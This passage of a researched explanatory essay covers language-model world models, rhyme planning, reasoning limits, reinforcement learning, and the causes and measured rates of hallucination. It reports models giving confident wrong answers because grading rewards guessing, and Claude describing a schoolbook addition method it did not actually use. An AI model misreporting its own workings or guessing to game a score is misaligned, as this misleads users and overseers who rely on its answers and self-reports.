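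However, a probe can find information that a network never uses. So Li and colleagues altered the network's activity in the middle of a calculation until the probe reported one tile as, say, black instead of white. The moves the network then predicted were almost always legal on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left its activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

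The original probes had looked for black and white tiles and needed to be fairly complicated to find them. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network used a simpler code, recording each tile as empty, belonging to the player about to move, or belonging to the opponent. With this code, researchers could change the network's record of the board using basic vector arithmetic. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

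These networks were trained only to predict, so they are autocomplete in the strictest sense, yet they keep track of an Othello board. In at least one case, then, a system that predicts the next token knows more than which tokens go together. It is much less clear how far this applies to ordinary language. Othello has complete rules and a small board, and the network had millions of flawless games to learn from. People's writing about medicine or bridges is a patchier record of a far more complicated world. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that the general question "remains debated" and defines a world model modestly, as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. A model can have such a representation without being able to simulate the effects of acting on the world.

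### Choosing the rhyme first

A system that produces one word at a time could write a rhyming line by improvising most of it and then choosing a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

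To trace the calculation, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the real model, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at each position in turn, which had an effect only at the line break.

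In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. It also changed the earlier words in the line. After a line about the moon's gentle light, adding the feature for "green" produced the line "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose examples where the method worked, and they present the results only as proof that such a mechanism exists. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment in full because the model and the tools belong to Anthropic. In 2026 several groups looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download.

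Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. (Ameisen works at Anthropic and was one of Lindsey's co-authors.) They say a model plans if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. For example, in "Someone who handles financial records is…", the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right. (Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) When the researchers switched off the features for the coming word, models did worse on the "an" sentences. When they strengthened those features in cases where a model had failed, performance improved drastically.

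Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. The Qwen models mostly wrote the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the models wrote towards it.

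In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. The probe alone could not show whether the models used this information, so Ma and Rui replaced the activity with that from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect. Those two models carried the information at the line break but did not use it there, and relied on the last word of the first line instead.

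The most negative result comes from Jacopin (2026), who tested four very small models, with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, in *Planning or Improvisation?*. Adding a word's feature at the line break had a strong effect, but the word nearly always appeared as the first word of the new line, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he did nothing. That is what someone who thinks of these models as autocomplete would expect. Because his models were so small, Jacopin describes his result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of the Anthropic finding.

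Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 downloadable models, some with as few as a billion parameters. In those models, the first sign of a plan is a representation of the rhyme family, the sound the line has to end on. Representing a sound is easier than choosing a specific word, such as "rabbit", and building a sentence that leads to it. The best evidence of planning in this stricter sense is still for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size helps within a model family, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma and showed no effect at the line break.

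These findings concern a single line of verse, so they are weak evidence about whether a model could follow a plan through a week of work. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why later training might matter. When a model training on text wrongly predicts "a", the training program still continues from the document's correct "an", so failing to look ahead produces only one wrong token. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake and may lose the reward. That should create more pressure to plan, though none of these experiments measured it.

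In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a broader finding in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues. The paper introduces a tool that estimates which concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how each pattern of activity affects later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers compare the resulting set of concepts to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, questioned the team during the work and published a commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). If the finding holds up, a model keeps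 some concepts ready for use well beyond the next token. The finding concerns how the model handles information and leaves open whether anything is conscious.

### The dispute over reasoning

A model could keep track of a board and choose its rhymes in advance and still be poor at reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models are more limited than they look. They tested models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

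Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the failures were partly due to the design of the tests. The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* discs, so solutions to the largest puzzles exceeded the permitted length of an answer. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models got a zero for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi moves, models could write it.

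Even without limits on output, a longer solution gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently, will list them all without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. A person working in their head would do worse, but that would not show that the person cannot reason.

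One of Apple's observations still holds despite these replies. A model that could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring 31 moves failed a river-crossing puzzle requiring only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few worked examples of river crossings of that size. If they are right, a puzzle's familiarity mattered more than its length, as one would expect from a system that relies on its training text.

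Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model any ability it did not have before. They compared each trained model with its base model using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

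A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model averages 6 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or over 99 per cent. The trained model still solves only A.

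Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the workings for the hardest problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 of those it had given at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find good answers more reliably but does not teach it new ways to reason. Training a model on a stronger model's output did extend what it could solve.

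If that conclusion held generally, "autocomplete" would be fairer than its critics allow, since everything a reasoning model can do would already be present in what it learned from text. Even so, making an answer easier to reach is a large change. A person who wants a proof cannot read 256 attempts to find the good one, and an agent that needs ten correct steps in a row will almost never finish if each comes up only once in a hundred tries. The models compared were also small by commercial standards and had comparatively short training. Yue and colleagues refer to "current" methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration and practice with tools might do more.

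*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that the right training can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, typically from easier to harder. A model that would solve a hard problem once in a million attempts will practically never earn a reward for it. If practice on easier problems first raises its chances to one in a hundred, the hard problem starts to produce rewards too, and the model can learn from them. In that case, the earlier limit came from sampling rather than from the training objective. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore looks more like a result of how people were training models in early 2025 than a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning, though it will take more than one result to settle that.

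### Problems without a published answer

The best way to check whether a model is repeating its training text is to give it a problem whose answer isn't in that text. ARC-AGI-3, a test released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, puts the player into small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all the environments, but the best model scored about half a per cent at the release.

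In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that runs the loop around a model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported a score of 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long text. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference comes from which text the harness kept available to it. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the predictor alone can do in such an environment. The foundation did not treat either score as proof of general intelligence.

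Language models have improved about as fast at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and in September 2026 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in the benchmark and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so it is an imperfect test for an OpenAI model.

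Even allowing generously for all this, the results are hard to reconcile with Bergstrom and West's advice not to believe that language models are "capable of logical reasoning". The results do not show which part of the training produced them. To find out whether Astra's base model could already produce the answers, somebody would have to run it hundreds of times on the same problems.

### What the word still gets right

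Every current chatbot and agent of this kind can still act only by adding tokens to a text. It can't remove a token once the software has added it, but it can write a correction afterward. Most of its information about the world comes from the first stage of training, so it's likely to be least reliable on subjects people have written little about. "Autocomplete" is therefore still a sensible warning for someone deciding how much to trust an answer about an obscure disease or a small town's bus timetable.

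The word "autocomplete" also helps explain what models write about themselves. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit, and combining them to get 95. Bergstrom and West are right that these systems do not reason the way people do, but when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

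That is how people explain addition, and the training text must contain many such explanations. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes, and that its explanation imitates those written by people. A user who asks a model why it gave an answer may therefore get a plausible account that has little to do with how the model reached it.

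## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence, and how often do they do it now?

The score used to train a model on text does not measure truth, but this only partly explains hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if every sentence in the training text were true, a model that imitated it well would still write false ones. It also predicts which falsehoods the model would write. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

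The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The confident tone is easier to explain than the wrong dates. Obituaries and biographies give dates of birth without hedging, and a model trained on them learns to do the same.

### Why true training text is not enough

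The argument compares the task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones with the task of writing only valid ones. Any model that writes text can also do the sorting, if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model makes many mistakes in sorting, it must also write many errors.

To make this exact, let *V* be the set of plausible statements that are valid and *E* the set of plausible statements that are errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. The training text contains only valid statements. Half of the sorting test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half of errors picked at random. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then, for any base model,

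error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term δ measures a weak form of calibration. A model is fully calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance. The term δ measures only the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the sorter accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Training on text pushes δ towards zero, because if that total were too high or too low, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's score.

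The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the sorter can make. The sorter accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model writes it at least as often as it turns up among the random errors. The sorter rejects a valid statement only when the model gives that statement a low probability, meaning 1/|*E*| or less. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text, but only a few of the ones it writes can be valid, since there are at most |*V*| valid statements, and the rest are errors.

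Suppose a model has no information about some group of people and spreads its guesses about their birthdays evenly over 365 days. Every statement then falls just below the threshold, so the sorter rejects them all and gets the valid half of the test wrong, an error rate of one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the formula gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

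Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns, but knowing a million birthdays does not help with the next one. How often a base model gets such facts wrong therefore depends on how many of them its training text left out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20 per cent of further birthday questions will be about birthdays the text left out. A model may well remember a birthday it has seen once, but the share of such birthdays indicates how many it has never seen.

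With *s* for the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *m* for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and *N* for the number of training examples, the bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For a calibrated model with *s* = 20 per cent, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19 per cent, and a million give only about 8. The figure of "at least 20%" that Kalai and colleagues use as an illustration is therefore a good approximation only for very large amounts of text.

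The bound assumes that the facts are random and independent of each other, that there is only one way to write each of them, that the questions resemble those in the training text, and that the training text has no errors. Real text has many errors, which should make models err more, since a base model will also repeat popular myths. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper can define errors as falsehoods only because it assumes that the training text contains none.

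Models can make errors even when they aren't missing any facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. Models process text as tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Better methods can remove errors of this kind, but reasoning can't give a model the birthday of someone who wasn't in the text it learned from.

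### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing at a birthday, but this has only partly worked. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing, even when the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

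OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 per cent. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

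The alternative is to charge for wrong answers. Choose a level of confidence *t* below which a model should decline, and make a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so the expected score from answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60 per cent confident then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers and should decline. Under ordinary grading the same answer is worth +0.6. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9, which might suit questions about drug doses better than questions about football.

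Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the SimpleQA ranking, giving o4-mini 20.3 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini 20.7. With a penalty of 3 points per error, they would score −201 and −56, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0. This calculation is a little unfair to the models, because nobody had told them about such a penalty.

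In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to see what happens when the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. They also tried a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The models also declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the remedy all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

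This shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing and that current models are overconfident even when they are told the penalty for an error. It doesn't show that grading is the main reason hallucination persists. Testing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. The explanation is still plausible, because developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores. The reinforcement learning described in the previous section also rewards guessing if its checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The grading explanation is convenient for OpenAI, since it spreads the blame across everyone who publishes a benchmark.

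### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, which is given for every input by a "ground truth function". They use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every ground truth function that a computer could calculate.

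The usual way to prove this sort of result is a diagonal argument. It numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then makes the right answer to question 1 differ from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. The argument is sound, but it only guarantees one error per model, on a question whose answer was chosen to make that model wrong. It doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or history, because a model could fail on infinitely many questions that hardly anybody ever asks. Suzuki and colleagues make this objection in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

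Whether hallucination is inevitable depends even more on how it is defined. If any departure from the correct output counts, then "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever an answer exists. Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as a hallucination, and under their definition hallucination is avoidable. Their counterexample is a program with a database of answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but few people would find it useful.

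Their lower bound is therefore a result about base models, and it applies when δ is small, as training on text tends to make it. Post-training can increase δ. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning much less so. Poor calibration of that kind doesn't guarantee fewer falsehoods, but a model can usefully depart from its training text by declining to answer where the text would have given a date.

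OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This is true in principle, but a model that abstains when uncertain can still make errors. If it knows exactly how confident it should be and answers only when it is at least 90 per cent sure, up to a tenth of its answers can still be wrong. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent reduces errors, but the model then declines more questions that it would have got right. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce the full range of valid ones.

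*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless calls hallucination "an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models", not a temporary engineering problem. But one of the four causes it lists is that benchmarks reward confident fabrication, and people can change benchmarks. The proofs support the weaker claim that a model that attempts every question will get some wrong. How many falsehoods a particular product states has to be measured.

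### Answers from memory

Published error rates are hard to compare because they depend on how hard the questions are, what the models can look up, and whether a refusal counts as a failure. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57 per cent of cases.

AA-Omniscience is one test that counts refusals separately from wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched it with about 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so a model with a rate of 80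 per cent may be wrong on only a small part of the whole test.

The table below uses published figures to calculate how models responded to every 100 questions. The first two rows use the original question set. The last two use Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy. All figures are rounded.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | "Hallucination rate" |
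|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Original | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

In April, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test, but when it did not answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but still gives a wrong answer to most of the rest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable but less than a quarter as many wrong ones. Under ordinary grading, which has no penalty for errors, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. If each wrong answer loses one point, Carbon scores 54 and Fable 46. If each lost three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

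Some models have become much better at abstaining, but not all of the most knowledgeable ones have. Artificial Analysis reported that the best net score on the original questions was 33 in April. By September the best was 44, from GPT-6 Astra. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the new set, at 4 per cent. The lowest rate on the old set was 17 per cent in April.

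A low hallucination rate means little unless the model can also answer questions correctly. In September MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but it is a tiny model that could hardly have answered many of the questions correctly. OpenAI makes the related point that a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model that has some Māori must assess whether it has enough to answer.

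These rates are also a poor guide to how often models err in everyday use, because the questions are meant to be difficult. People ask about the capital of France far more often than about obscure tax law, and models rarely get capitals wrong because they appear so often in the training text.

### Answers with search, and summaries

A model that can search the web can look up a fact, such as a birthday, instead of recalling it. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, measures how much this helps. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions in a short conversation. An answer can fail because it cites a source that doesn't exist or one that doesn't support the claim.

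In a test published in early 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent without search. Search reduced the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. Both models have since had successors, so the best systems now probably have different rates.

With search, the share of references that Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong on the research questions fell from 38.6 to 7 per cent. Invented references have embarrassed lawyers in court (see the next section). Claims that the cited source did not support were still common, though they fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. This error is arguably worse for a careful reader, because the link works and the page is about the right subject, so finding the mistake requires reading the page closely.

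Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers containing more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better on most tests by making up an answer.

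Models make errors far less often when they only have to summarise a document they are given. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, keeps a leaderboard of how often models' summaries contain claims the document does not make. In May 2026 the best model did this in 1.8 per cent of its summaries, and the small GPT-5.4-nano did it in 3.1 per cent. The test does not measure whether the claims are true, so a summary passes if it repeats a false statement from the document and fails if it adds a true fact from elsewhere.

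On HalluHard, GPT-5-nano, an earlier model of the same small type, hallucinated in 85.1 per cent of cases. This is a large contrast with the summary results, even allowing for the difference between the tests. A small model can copy accurately from a page without knowing much about the world, so its score on summaries does not reliably show how well it will answer a question from memory.

### Answers about the news

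The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC led the largest study of AI assistants' answers about news, which the EBU published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Every broadcaster put the same 30 questions to each assistant and asked it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the source did not express).

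Of the 2,709 answers rated in the study, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some kind. The most common significant problem was poor or missing sourcing, in 31 per cent of answers. Missing context was a significant problem in 14 per cent. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20 per cent, although headlines about the study tended to suggest that nearly half of the answers were false.

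Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the rates for the other three assistants ranged from 30 to 37 per cent. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented a satirical radio sketch as evidence, altered a quotation from the sketch and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

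The share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing varied widely with the question. It was 9 per cent when the assistants were asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and 47 per cent when they were asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a figure that kept changing. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in an earlier BBC study.

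The journalists were rating products that compete with their employers for readers, and some of the criteria call for judgement. Their employers also have a strong interest in how assistants credit them. But the journalists know the stories well, and a reader who can't find the source of a claim has a real problem even if the claim is true. Among answers the BBC rated, the share with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in the first study to 37 per cent in the second, months later.

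When the study came out, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), it was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests it had no newer ones. The same article reports that 10 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news. The 2025 survey had found 7 per cent.

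The closest thing to a follow-up is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published in autumn 2026. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an account from the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July, for a total of about 7,700 answers. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established myths.

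The chatbots' mistakes were mostly about facts that had changed. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave a weekly allowance for asylum seekers that the government had replaced in June 2025. Some models were inconsistent about when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly gave the women's team's 2025 victory, and on others they answered 2022.

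Gemini made a subtler error about the number of migrants who reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the people who arrived on 1 August. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date. The test had only 22 questions, so it is more useful for showing how answers vary from day to day than for estimating a general error rate.

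## When are people worse off with an AI system than without one?

A hallucination does harm only when somebody acts on it. A lawyer who files a chatbot's false claim in court may lose a client, but a reader who looks up the claim and finds it false has wasted a few minutes. Whether people are worse off depends partly on how many errors they catch, how long the checking takes and how much harm the missed errors do.

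### What one answer is worth

The formula in the opening section, with *p* for the share of right answers and *b* for the gain from each, left out checking. To include it, let *q* be the share of errors that the user catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking (no longer the cost of a wrong answer). The average value of the system per task is then

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *L* − *c*.

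This assumes that users who catch an error lose only the time they spent checking and are otherwise as well off as they would have been without the system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer saves 10 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 300. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and its users spend two minutes on each answer and catch 60 per cent of the errors. On average, the system saves them 9.5 − 6 − 2 = 1.5 minutes per task. Then the developer raises the accuracy to 96 per cent. The users relax, spend one minute on each answer and catch only 10 per cent of the errors. The average saving is now 9.6 − 10.8 − 1 = −2.2 minutes, so the users are worse off with the more accurate system than with no system.

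| Accuracy | Errors caught | Minutes of checking | Value per task (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 2 | +1.5 |
| 96% | 10% | 1 | −2.2 |
| 96% | 60% | 2 | +2.8 |
| 99% | 60% | 2 | +6.7 |
| 99% | 0% | 0 | +6.9 |

The last two rows show that people are sometimes right to stop checking. Checking is worthwhile when catching errors saves more time on average than the checking takes, that is, when (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. Two minutes of checking save nine minutes on average at 95 per cent accuracy but only 1.8 at 99 per cent, where the user may as well skip the check.

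Automation bias is a problem when people stop checking a system's answers even though checking would still be worthwhile. Even people who aren't lazy can easily do this, because they rarely know how often the system is right and have to guess from experience. If a system is right 96 per cent of the time, about one new user in eight would see no mistake in the first fifty answers and might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to catch.

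The loss also often falls on someone other than the user. If the users in the first row bore only a tenth of the 300 minutes, two minutes of checking would save them 0.9 minutes on average, so they would have no selfish reason to check. Checking would still save nine minutes on average across everyone affected.

In real cases, nobody knows all five quantities. A controlled trial avoids this problem by comparing people who have the system with similar people who do not.

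### People asking about their symptoms

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll which found that 32 per cent of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other professional.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well language models help people assess medical symptoms. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama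 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, which mostly meant a search engine or their own knowledge. One group of doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and a second group had drawn up the list of relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group did better than these participants, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

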